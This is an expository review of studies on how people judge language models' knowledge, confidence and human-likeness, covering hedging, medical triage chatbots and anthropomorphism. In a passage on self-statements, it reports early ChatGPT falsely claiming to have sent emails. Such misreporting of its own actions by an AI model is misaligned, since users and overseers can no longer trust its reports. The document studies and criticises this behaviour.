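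Swoopes and colleagues tested a smaller change, which was to colour the sentences that match across ten answers. Google's Bard had already offered three drafts of an answer, but readers had to find the differences themselves. Colouring should make this quicker, and some participants found it helpful. It did not measurably reduce workload, perhaps because people had to learn what the colours meant or did not read all ten answers closely. The researchers plan to use eye tracking to find out whether people compare the answers at all.

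## How users judge what a model knows and can do

Users cannot test an assistant on every question before deciding what to use it for, so they try a few and guess from the answers what else it can do. People judge each other the same way. If a new colleague correctly explains a college physics problem, you would trust her with a child's arithmetic homework, but you would have learned nothing about her knowledge of Japanese literature.

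A person who can answer a hard question can usually answer easier ones on the same subject, because human abilities build on each other in a familiar order. Schools teach arithmetic before calculus, so someone who can do calculus has had years of practice at arithmetic. A language model doesn't learn in that order. Whether it answers correctly depends on its training text, its later training and sometimes small details of wording, so it may get a hard question right and an easy one wrong.

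In an example from *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), Meta's open model Llama 2 70B correctly identified which position Claire was playing after teammates had swapped places during a soccer match. People who saw a model get this right became more confident that it could answer an almost identical question about Alice, which Llama 2 got wrong.

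### Predicting how people generalise

Vafa and colleagues studied these guesses with an online survey. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, one covering school and professional subjects and the other covering tasks that are hard for language models.

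For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, respondents didn't change their estimate, so the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change respondents' estimates, and used more of those pairs in the next stage. They collected 18,972 judgements in total.

Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, the trained BERT model could tell which was which 81 percent of the time. A rule based only on whether the model's first answer was right scored 60 percent, and GPT-4, with ten examples in its prompt, scored 64 percent. So people generalise in similar enough ways for a program to learn the pattern.

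Mistakes had more influence than successes. BERT predicted that people would change their minds in 46 percent of cases after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. In one example, seeing a model correctly answer a basic question about colour would barely change people's expectations about a difficult chemistry question, but seeing it fail probably would. That reasoning is sensible when judging a person, since a chemist who doesn't know basic facts about colour is probably not a good one, but it is less reliable for a model.

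### How a more capable model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues describe two imaginary models. Model 1 answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. Model 2 answers every arithmetic and multivariable calculus question correctly but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable calculus. Model 2 is at least as good as Model 1 on every question.

Suppose a student has 300 mathematics questions, 100 of each of three kinds. She sees that Model 1 can only do arithmetic, so she gives it the 100 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. She sees that Model 2 does multivariable calculus well, so she assumes it can do all mathematics and gives it all 300 questions. It gets 200 right and 100 wrong.

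If she gains 1 point for each correct answer and loses α points for each wrong one, she gets 100 points from Model 1 and 200 − 100α from Model 2. When errors matter little, say α = 0.1, she does much better with Model 2, which gives her 190 points. When α = 10, she loses 800 points by using Model 2, even though it is the better model, because she misjudged where it would fail.

A careful user would demand more confidence when errors do more harm. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to her and a wrong one loses her α. If she thinks an answer has probability b of being right, using it gains her b − α(1 − b) on average, which is positive only when b is above α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50 percent when α = 1 and 99 percent when α = 99.

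To find out whether real models mislead people like this, the researchers used BERT's predictions of what people would believe and compared them with what eight models got right. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score was

average of [y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)] / average of [y + α(1 − y)]

A model scores well if people can predict which questions it will get right. As α rises, the score depends more on whether people doubt the model on the questions it gets wrong.

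| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50 and 90 percent thresholds and worst at 99 percent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence and lead them to use the models too widely when mistakes have serious consequences.

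The calculus example proves that this can happen, but the table is weak evidence that it did with GPT-4. At the 99 percent threshold, the score is close to the average doubt people would have about the questions a model gets wrong, which was about 38 percent for GPT-4 and 39 percent for Alpaca. Such a small difference could easily come from the sample of 500 question pairs or from errors in BERT's predictions.

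The score also doesn't reward a model for making fewer mistakes, because it divides by a total that shrinks as mistakes decrease. Suppose one model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, and people give each of its answers a 65 percent chance of being right. Another gets 50 wrong, and people give each answer a 60 percent chance. With α = 99, the second model scores higher, 0.402 against 0.375, even though it would mislead people far more often. Respondents also judged an unnamed model from a single answer, and someone who has used the same assistant for a year may have a much better idea of its weaknesses.

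### What users think the model knows

A user who knows roughly what a model is good at still has to decide whether a particular answer is right. She usually sees only the words on the screen, not the model's probabilities.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. They first recorded the model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability that GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, they asked GPT-4o mini whether its own answer was true and took the probability it assigned to "true". They then had the model explain its answer, showed people the explanation and asked them how likely the answer was to be right. In one illustration, the model assigns its answer a probability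 of 0.46 and the user assigns it 0.95.

Users' confidence poorly predicted which answers were right. The table gives the chance that users were more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Model | Model's own confidence | Users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% |

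Users were also too confident overall. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, their confidence was off by about 29 percentage points on average, and people who thought they knew a topic well did no better than people who didn't.

Some of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers wanted an even spread of model confidence, so they used a larger share of hard questions than the full benchmark has, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. Someone who expected an ordinary mix would have guessed too high even with good judgement. But this can't explain the figures in the table, because guessing too high on every answer doesn't change which answers people trust more.

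In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34, while some replies had only about nine, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A detailed explanation from a person is some evidence of knowledge, because most people struggle to talk for long about something they don't understand, but a model can write a long, fluent explanation for almost any answer.

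In the same experiment, Steyvers and colleagues prompted the models to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", regardless of their actual confidence. Users' confidence in the answers rose and fell with the wording. The researchers then kept only the judgements where the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "not sure" when its confidence was low. In these cases, users' confidence was closer to the answers' actual accuracy for all three models, and users were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

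The improvement was simulated, since no participant used an assistant whose wording always matched its confidence. It also didn't help people choose better answers themselves. After judging the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, participants gave their own, which matched the model's 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's answer was right 39 percent of the time. If the model gives B a probability of 0.46 and you know nothing about the subject, B may still be your best guess. Knowing that the answer is uncertain helps only if you can act on it, such as by looking the answer up.

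### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers with links, which they believed came from a search engine called "AI system A". The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and chosen the questions so that half the answers were wrong.

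One group saw the AI's answers unchanged. For a second group, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for a third, half began with a phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group saw no AI answers. The software chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

| | No AI | Plain answers | "I'm not sure" | "It's not clear" |
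|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the system | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Gave the correct answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the system's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | – | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

People who saw "I'm not sure" copied the system less and were right more often than people who saw plain answers. According to a further analysis, they did better because they accepted fewer wrong answers. But they were also less keen to use the system. One participant found it too "non-committal" to trust, although the group's average rating of its trustworthiness hardly changed. A company that adds expressions of uncertainty to its assistant may lose some users, even if those who stay make fewer mistakes.

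It is less clear that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear". The impersonal wording had no significant effect on agreement or accuracy compared with plain answers, but the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other on these measures either. When Kim and colleagues compared hedged with unhedged answers inside each group, agreement fell from 84.7 to 70.9 percent with "It's not clear" and from 79.5 to 73.4 percent with "I'm not sure", though the second drop could have been chance.

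In the "I'm not sure" group, people were about as accurate on the unhedged answers as on the hedged ones. Perhaps seeing several hedges made them more careful with all of the system's answers, which would explain how random hedges could help. If so, random hedges would help mainly when a system is often wrong, as this one was. With a system that is right 95 percent of the time, the same caution would mostly waste people's time or lead them to reject good answers.

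The people with no AI answers did best and took less time per question, 1.57 minutes compared with 2.13 for people who saw plain answers. Ninety-three percent of them searched the internet, compared with 19 percent of those who saw plain answers. For most of the latter group, the system had replaced a search that would have served them better. When an answer began with "I'm not sure," people searched 34 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for unhedged answers in the same group.

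Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that publicly available models seldom expressed doubt, even when they were wrong. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence, an average of 47 percent of the confident answers were wrong. People in the experiments relied heavily on answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty.

### What a model says about itself

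Users treat a model's statements about its own knowledge, including hedges, as evidence. One of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." It is often reasonable to treat a person's statements this way. A doctor who says she is unsure has usually noticed something, such as a symptom that doesn't fit, and she can remember whether she has treated the condition before.

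A model's statements about itself can have very different causes. Steyvers and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about two carts that collide and stick together, and it correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When instructed to sound unsure about the same answer, it said the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. The doubt came from the instruction, not from any difficulty with the question.

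Chat assistants can also misstate their own abilities. Early versions of ChatGPT claimed to have sent emails. Schulman told Patel that this happened because the model "would try to play the assistant". About 30 training examples largely corrected the problem.

This was easy to fix, which is good for developers but also gives users a reason not to read too much into what a model says about itself. If 30 examples can change a model's answer from "of course I sent that email" to "I can't send emails", then both answers mainly reflect what the model learned to say. The second was true because OpenAI's staff knew what the software could do and wrote the examples accordingly. If the company later connected the assistant to a mail server, the model might keep denying that it could send email until someone changed its training or mentioned the connection in the system message.

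Users can check some of an assistant's claims about what it knows and can do more easily than others. A user can test whether it can send email by asking it to email her own address. A claim to be sure about a drug's side effects is much harder to test, because a user who asks about them probably doesn't know enough to judge the answer.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the questions and people judged the answers. Outside a laboratory, users also have to decide what to ask and what to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process with 1,298 people in the UK between August and October 2024.

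Each participant imagined being the patient in a written scenario, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. They chose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

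The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenario directly. People who chatted with the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent of cases, which was worse than the group without a chatbot. The chatbot users were also no better than that group at choosing what to do. Across all groups, people chose the right course of action 43 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

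The transcripts show roughly where the information got lost.

| | Named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model, given the whole scenario | 91–99% |
| Model, at some point in a chat with a user | 66–73% |
| User, in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

Part of the loss occurred before the model had named a relevant condition. In 16 of the 30 chats the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. In 7 of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Other users asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invite a narrow answer.

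Some users also left out the right condition after the model had named it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, of which only 34 percent were relevant. Users' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39 percent were relevant, so users chose barely better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions. Some of the drop occurred because shorter lists have fewer chances to include a relevant condition. When explaining their choices, two users in the sample seemed to have relied on the model's manner, and one of them said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately withheld some symptoms and later used them to test the model's suggestions.

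The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A user who had tried the first message would reasonably have expected the same advice for the second.

### What a chat test adds to a benchmark

A medical benchmark would have predicted little about how well users did. Bean and colleagues gave the three models 236 exam questions on the same conditions, and the models mostly reached the 60 percent needed to pass. For several scenarios, a model scored above 80 percent on the related exam questions while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the scenario right.

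An exam question includes the facts needed to answer it, usually chosen by somebody who knew the answer, but a patient doesn't know which facts matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the "preformulation gap" and points out that closing it has always been doctors' job. It cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's own account agreed with the final one in 66 cases. A chat test can measure whether a model asks for the missing facts and whether the user then notices and acts on the right suggestion.

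Using a second language model to play the patient was a poor substitute for real users here, though it is cheaper than recruiting people. The simulated patients named relevant conditions 61 percent of the time, far more often than real users, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real users would find difficult. They were also much too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

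The test was partly artificial, since participants were not ill and could know only what the scenario told them. Someone with a real headache could answer any follow-up question about it, but might be too frightened to think clearly. The scenarios covered common conditions, which people may recognise without help.

Results can be very different for people with medical training. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those who used a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5 percent of cases, compared with 32.4 percent for those who didn't. For one uncommon blood vessel disease, 85 percent of students with a model got the diagnosis right, while none without a model did. Medical students know which findings to report and can judge whether a suggestion fits. The model may also have had more room to help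 because the students could not simply recognise the diseases.

### Tests of newer models

The models in the UK experiment are now two years old. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but don't know whether users would benefit. Several 2026 tests cover newer systems, but they used written cases or messages instead of members of the public.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. In 52 percent of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers,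 but all three models sometimes underestimated the urgency.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the ChatGPT Health test was too much like an exam. The system had to choose A, B, C or D and could not ask questions, restrictions that a patient at home would not impose. The researchers tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 scenarios, both in the exam format and as patient-style messages, and they attribute the failures to the format.

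They are right that a test should let the model ask questions. But a message written in a patient's style is easier for the model than a real patient's message if its writer knows the diagnosis and includes the symptoms that matter. In the UK experiment, models did worse in conversation than when they received the whole case, partly because real users left out details. To find out whether the 2026 models have overcome this, researchers would need to ask members of the public to describe the symptoms in their own words, and record what those people decide to do.

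## Human-likeness and trust

A man who asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg and then types "thank you" may be doing so out of habit, as he would thank a stranger who gave him directions, or because he thinks the chatbot has a mind and would like to be thanked. Even if we knew which, we couldn't tell whether he believes the answer.

Users can respond to a chatbot socially without believing it has a mind or trusting its answers. Trust also doesn't depend on belief in a mind, since people trust calculators and may distrust a salesman. People who warn about human-like assistants often assume that users come to think of a chatbot as a person because it talks like one, and therefore believe what it says, but each of these steps needs its own evidence.

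### ELIZA and the habit of being social

People talked to machines long before language models existed. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program at MIT that conversed with users through a typewriter connected to a computer. The program looked for keywords in the user's sentence, picked the one with the highest rank and tried the patterns attached to it until one matched the sentence.

One ELIZA pattern matches "you", followed by any number of words and then "me". It splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A second rule drops the first part, keeps "hate" and builds the reply "What makes you think I hate you". Any other verb would work equally well, because the program doesn't use the verb's meaning. If the sentence has no keyword, ELIZA types a stock remark such as "Please go on" or goes back to something the user said earlier.

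The best-known set of rules made ELIZA reply roughly like a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If you tell a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and he says "Tell me about boats", you assume he has a reason for asking. In Weizenbaum's account, users make the same assumption about the program. This assumption maintains their sense that someone is listening, and they then credit the program with knowledge and insight.

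Some people who tried ELIZA were very hard to convince that it was not human. In an often-repeated story, Weizenbaum's secretary was outraged to learn that he could read the logs of her conversations with it. Unlike the people who needed convincing, she may well have known that ELIZA was a program and confided in it anyway. These are anecdotes and don't show how common such reactions were.

Clifford Nass and other researchers later studied such behaviour under the heading "computers are social actors". *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding as people applying social rules to machines even when they know the machine is not human. *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes it as users attributing human characteristics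 to computers. The second description goes further, since a person can follow a social rule without believing anything false about the machine.

What people say about a machine doesn't reliably show what they believe about it. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users consistently ascribed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledged had none. Similarly, a driver might say that her car doesn't want to start without believing that it has desires.

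### How many people think a chatbot has a mind

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults in the summer of 2024 whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences, on a scale from 1 ("clearly does not") to 100 ("clearly has"). About 57 percent chose a number above 1, so most did not completely rule it out, but the median answer was 6, very close to a firm no.

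An earlier survey by Colombatto and Fleming asked the same question in July 2023. In that survey, 67 percent chose a number above 1, and the average was 25.6, compared with 21.5 a year later. Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the two samples differed. Other evidence links using ChatGPT to attributing more consciousness to it, so a fall over time would be surprising.

The 2024 participants also rated ChatGPT on 20 mental capacities. Ratings averaged 59 out of 100 for capacities related to intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, and 12 for those related to experience, such as fear, happiness and guilt.

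Most people seemed to see a mind in GPT-4o in the first of two studies in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with the model for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food, then rated it on five-point scales. Ninety percent rated it as at least somewhat intelligent, 78 percent as empathetic and 75 percent as conscious.

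The two results conflict less than they appear to. After a pleasant chat, a person can choose 4 out of 5 for "conscious" without much thought, whereas the scale from 1 to 100 had a clear "no" at one end. The samples also came from different countries. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked people to explain in their own words what had or hadn't made the chatbot seem human, fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness. About 32 percent mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24 percent whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and 22.5 percent how fast it replied.

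These percentages are rough, because a language model sorted the answers into categories and two researchers who sorted a sample often disagreed with each other. The question also invited remarks about behaviour, since users can observe how fast a chatbot replies but not whether it is conscious. Still, it seems unlikely that three quarters of the participants had a considered belief that the chatbot was conscious.

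The assistant's wording affects these impressions. According to *AI models as consciousness attributors*, an earlier survey found that emotional expression and self-reflection did more than apparent knowledge to make a language model seem conscious, although the same cue could have opposite effects on different people. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of self-reflection. Kim and colleagues found that a similar phrase, "I'm not sure, but", made people copy fewer of an AI system's answers. So the same phrase might make an assistant seem more conscious and also make users more careful with its answers.

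Technical knowledge doesn't always prevent people from seeing a mind in a chatbot. In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that LaMDA was sentient because it could apparently discuss its emotions and self-awareness. Google rejected the claim.

### Whether people who see a mind take more advice

Colombatto and colleagues also tested whether people's beliefs about ChatGPT were related to how much they followed its advice. Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw a choice attributed to ChatGPT and could switch their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants' answers, which let the researchers control its accuracy. It was right about 62 percent of the time, much like the participants' own first answers.

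When the advice disagreed with them, people switched 58 percent of the time. This barely changed their accuracy, which went from 62.7 to 63.1 percent.

People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious did not switch to its advice more often. The correlation was −0.10, and a Bayesian analysis found strong evidence against a positive correlation. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took more of its advice, while those who credited it with more feelings took somewhat less.

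When asked, however, people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25. If the researchers had used only a questionnaire, they would have concluded that people who believe a chatbot is conscious tend to trust it more.

The study did not change anyone's beliefs, so it can't show what those beliefs cause. People who often used companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice, and some other trait could explain both. Feelings were also irrelevant to the task. A user who asks whether to forgive her sister might give more weight to advice from a chatbot she thinks has emotions.

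### Making a chatbot more human-like in six countries

In their second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the chatbot. They recruited 2,400 people, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, and randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of GPT-4o.

The versions varied both the chatbot's design and how sociable it was. In the human-like design, the chatbot had a name, such as Alex, and a human emoji as its picture. It wrote informally, used emojis, and varied the length and speed of its replies. In the plain design, it had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral, consistent style. The sociable chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the unsociable one kept to facts and the task. All participants knew they were talking to a language model.

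The human-like design raised ratings by 0.20 points on a five-point scale from machine-like to human-like, and sociable conversation raised them by 0.18. Together they raised ratings by 0.39, about the sum of the separate effects. Neither change significantly affected how intelligent, competent or conscious the chatbot seemed.

To measure trust, the researchers had each participant play a game with the chatbot for points worth real money. The participant started with 100 points and could send any number of them to the chatbot, which received three times that number and could return any number of them. A participant who sent 50 points would finish with 125 if the chatbot returned 75, but with only 50 if it returned nothing.

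People sent practically the same amount to the most human-like version as to the plainest one, and the study was large enough to rule out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation. Ratings of trust did not rise significantly either. Engagement rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, as people wrote more to the most human-like version. That version also wrote more, though it wasn't instructed to, and each side's writing may have led the other to write more.

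Participants in the game learned beforehand that the chatbot's goal was to maximise its own points, so the number of points they sent measured whether they expected it to be generous. A person can expect a chatbot to keep the points and still believe its answer about boiling eggs. The questionnaire came closer to measuring trust in answers, since one item was about whether the information was correct. But the chat had been about favourite foods, so participants had little information to judge.

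### Differences between countries

In the first study, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot as more human-like (3.98 out of 5 on average) than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did (3.29). Some of this gap may come from how people in different countries use rating scales.

In the second study, the most human-like version seemed significantly more human than the plainest one to participants in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not to those in Egypt, India or Japan. The results for individual countries therefore don't fully support Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' claim that their changes reliably increased anthropomorphism in all the countries.

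Brazilians who used more human-like versions of the chatbot were more eager to use it again, saw it more as a friend and reported more trust. In Japan, people who used the version with human-like design but unsociable conversation reported lower levels of all three. The researchers suggest that Japanese users, who are more familiar with human-like machines, may be quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic. People may also dislike a chatbot that has a human name and uses emojis but shows no interest in the user. Because the Japanese result came from this mismatched version, it is weak evidence that Japanese users dislike human-likeness in general.

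Chance could also plausibly explain the differences between countries. Only about 100 people in each country used each version. The researchers compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, making 108 comparisons. About five would pass the usual 5 percent test even if no version had any effect. The researchers describe the country results as exploratory, but their conclusion that governance should adapt to each culture depends heavily on them. The lack of an overall effect on trust is much better supported than the claim that trust rises in Brazil and falls in Japan. Three of the four researchers work for Google, which sells chatbots, and the fourth was at Google Research during the project.

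### Warmth, competence and empathy

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied the chatbot's manner more finely, as well as how capable it seemed. Their 115 participants, mostly young adults in Los Angeles, each had 18 short interactions with a version of Google's Gemini 2.0, more than 2,000 in total.

For 58 of the participants, instructions to the model set its warmth and competence each to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the other 57, the instructions set cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) in the same way. Each participant encountered all nine combinations of levels and rated each on seven-point scales.

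| Raised from minimal to maximal | Change in human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant change | +2.31 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant change |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |

People trusted the chatbot because of its competence, while warmth made it seem human. A chatbot that shared the user's feelings seemed more human but no more trustworthy. This is consistent with the advice-taking experiment, where ratings of ChatGPT's intelligence correlated with following its advice, but ratings of its feelings did not.

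Warmth did raise trust a little, though, possibly because it made the assistant seem more competent. People rated the warmest versions 0.40 points more competent than the coldest, although the instructions about competence were the same. They may have taken friendliness as a sign of ability, which is the sort of mistake that critics of human-like design worry about. The warmer answers may also have been more useful. Kadambi and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, so their results can't separate these explanations.

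The effect of cognitive empathy on trust has a similar complication. Raising the chatbot's cognitive empathy from minimal to maximal increased participants' ratings of how well it understood feelings by only 0.31 points, but increased their ratings of its competence by 0.80. Participants may therefore have been responding mainly to better answers.

Going from minimal to medium warmth raised trust by 0.54 points, and going from medium to maximal warmth added almost nothing. A company whose assistant is already reasonably polite would gain little trust by making it gushing.

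Kadambi and colleagues found that competence had no significant effect on chatbots' human-likeness, either alone or in combination with warmth. This finding doesn't support their conclusion that the most human-like chatbots were both capable and kind.

Participants discussed biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. Those who discussed healthy living or relationships rated the chatbot as more human-like (about 4 points, compared with 3.3 for the factual subjects), but they did not trust it significantly more.

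### Why a student survey found no link

Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed a different group, 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, about their overall trust in ChatGPT and seven qualities that might explain it. Trust correlated most strongly with perceived expertise (0.55). Its correlation with human-likeness was 0.14, which was not statistically significant.

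The survey is too small to rule out a weak positive relationship, since its result is compatible with any correlation between roughly −0.05 and 0.31. Opposite reactions could also produce an average near zero. Ella, one of four students the researchers interviewed, said human-like touches made her distrust ChatGPT because "I feel like I'm being tricked." Another found its human-like way of communicating "absolutely terrifying" compared with Siri's clumsiness. If other students found the same qualities reassuring, the two reactions would partly cancel out.

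Unlike the experiments, the survey also had all its participants judge the same product, so it compared students who saw ChatGPT as more human with those who saw it as less human. Kadambi and colleagues had each person try both a cold chatbot and a warm one. The contrast would have been hard to miss, and participants who noticed it may have guessed what the study was about and adjusted their ratings. In the six-country experiment, each person used only one version, so they could not compare versions.

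The six-country experiment also changed human-likeness less, by about a tenth of the length of its scale, while going from minimal to maximal warmth in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment changed it by more than a fifth. In the latter, it was the lowest level of warmth that reduced trust. If the plainest chatbot in the six-country experiment was neutral rather than cold, it may have been closer to Kadambi and colleagues' medium level, and both experiments would then suggest that making an already acceptable chatbot warmer does little for trust.

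Other work finds a positive link between human-likeness and trust. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues let 60 people adjust a chatbot's personality with sliders, and these participants saw it as more human-like and reported more trust. But they also valued having control, which could have increased their trust by itself. A 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, cited by Ferrario and colleagues, combined experiments on text chatbots and found that human-like cues had a small positive effect on users' social responses. These responses included trust, liking, rapport and behaviour, so the average doesn't show how much trust changed.

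### The case for human-like assistants

In the ten-country study, 76 percent said they would prefer a chatbot more human-like than the one they had just used. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, warmth reduced frustration and made the chatbot seem more useful, although competence had a much larger effect on both.

Human-like conversation could help people who find formal interfaces intimidating. According to some of the work that Ferrario and colleagues reviewed, it can bring relief to people in distress and make them more open to care when no professional is available. Someone who would never fill in a form about their panic attacks might describe them to a chat assistant that responds kindly. These arguments are plausible, but only 6 of the 22 works in the review reported empirical studies, so the ethical debate rests largely on reasoning about what might happen.

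Trust also benefits users when it is deserved. If a cold manner makes them ignore a correct answer, a friendlier one helps them.

### The case against

The main objection is that manner can be a poor guide to accuracy. A kind doctor may be no better at diagnosis than a brusque one, but a patient can check her qualifications and complain if she is careless. A chatbot can be equally warm whether its answer is right or wrong, and training a model to be warm can affect its accuracy. The experiments suggest that a human-like manner adds little to trust in ordinary chats. None tested people who were frightened, lonely or making an important decision, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to medical or financial advice or to a personal crisis.

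People can become dependent on a chatbot without holding false beliefs about it or having much confidence in its facts. Someone may know that a companion chatbot has no feelings, doubt much of what it says and still talk to it every evening instead of ringing a friend. The six-country experiment found a rise in engagement, but its conversations lasted about four minutes, so it can't show whether people become dependent over months. Kadambi and colleagues cite a longitudinal study in which people who anthropomorphised a chatbot more also reported greater changes in how they related to other people. They also mention a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after developing an intense relationship with a chatbot. One case doesn't show how common the danger is, but it is a reason not to judge these products only by how average adults respond to a short chat about food.

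Warmth may also lead people to reveal more. Several works in the review by Ferrario and colleagues argue that users confide in a caring chatbot as they would in a friend, although a company receives what they type. Similarly, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to his chatbot ELIZA, although he could have set it up to record the conversation.

The interests of companies and users can diverge on all of this. A company earns more when people keep coming back, but if the habit is harmful, most of the harm falls on the users and those around them.

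### Changing the wording, the design and the rules

The most common proposal is that a chatbot should disclose that it is an AI. This prevents users from mistaking it for a person, as some of ELIZA's users did. But the chatbot can still seem human. In the ten-country study, 68 percent of participants rated it as human-like even though they knew it was an AI. The experiments can't show how much disclosure helps, because none of them left it out for comparison.

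Developers could also remove human-like cues. Ferrario and colleagues list names, avatars, emojis, typing indicators and phrases such as "I understand" and "I feel". A reply that begins "I understand how worrying that must be" could instead begin "Many people find this worrying" and still be kind. Some of the works they reviewed call for changes like this but don't specify designs or how to compare them.

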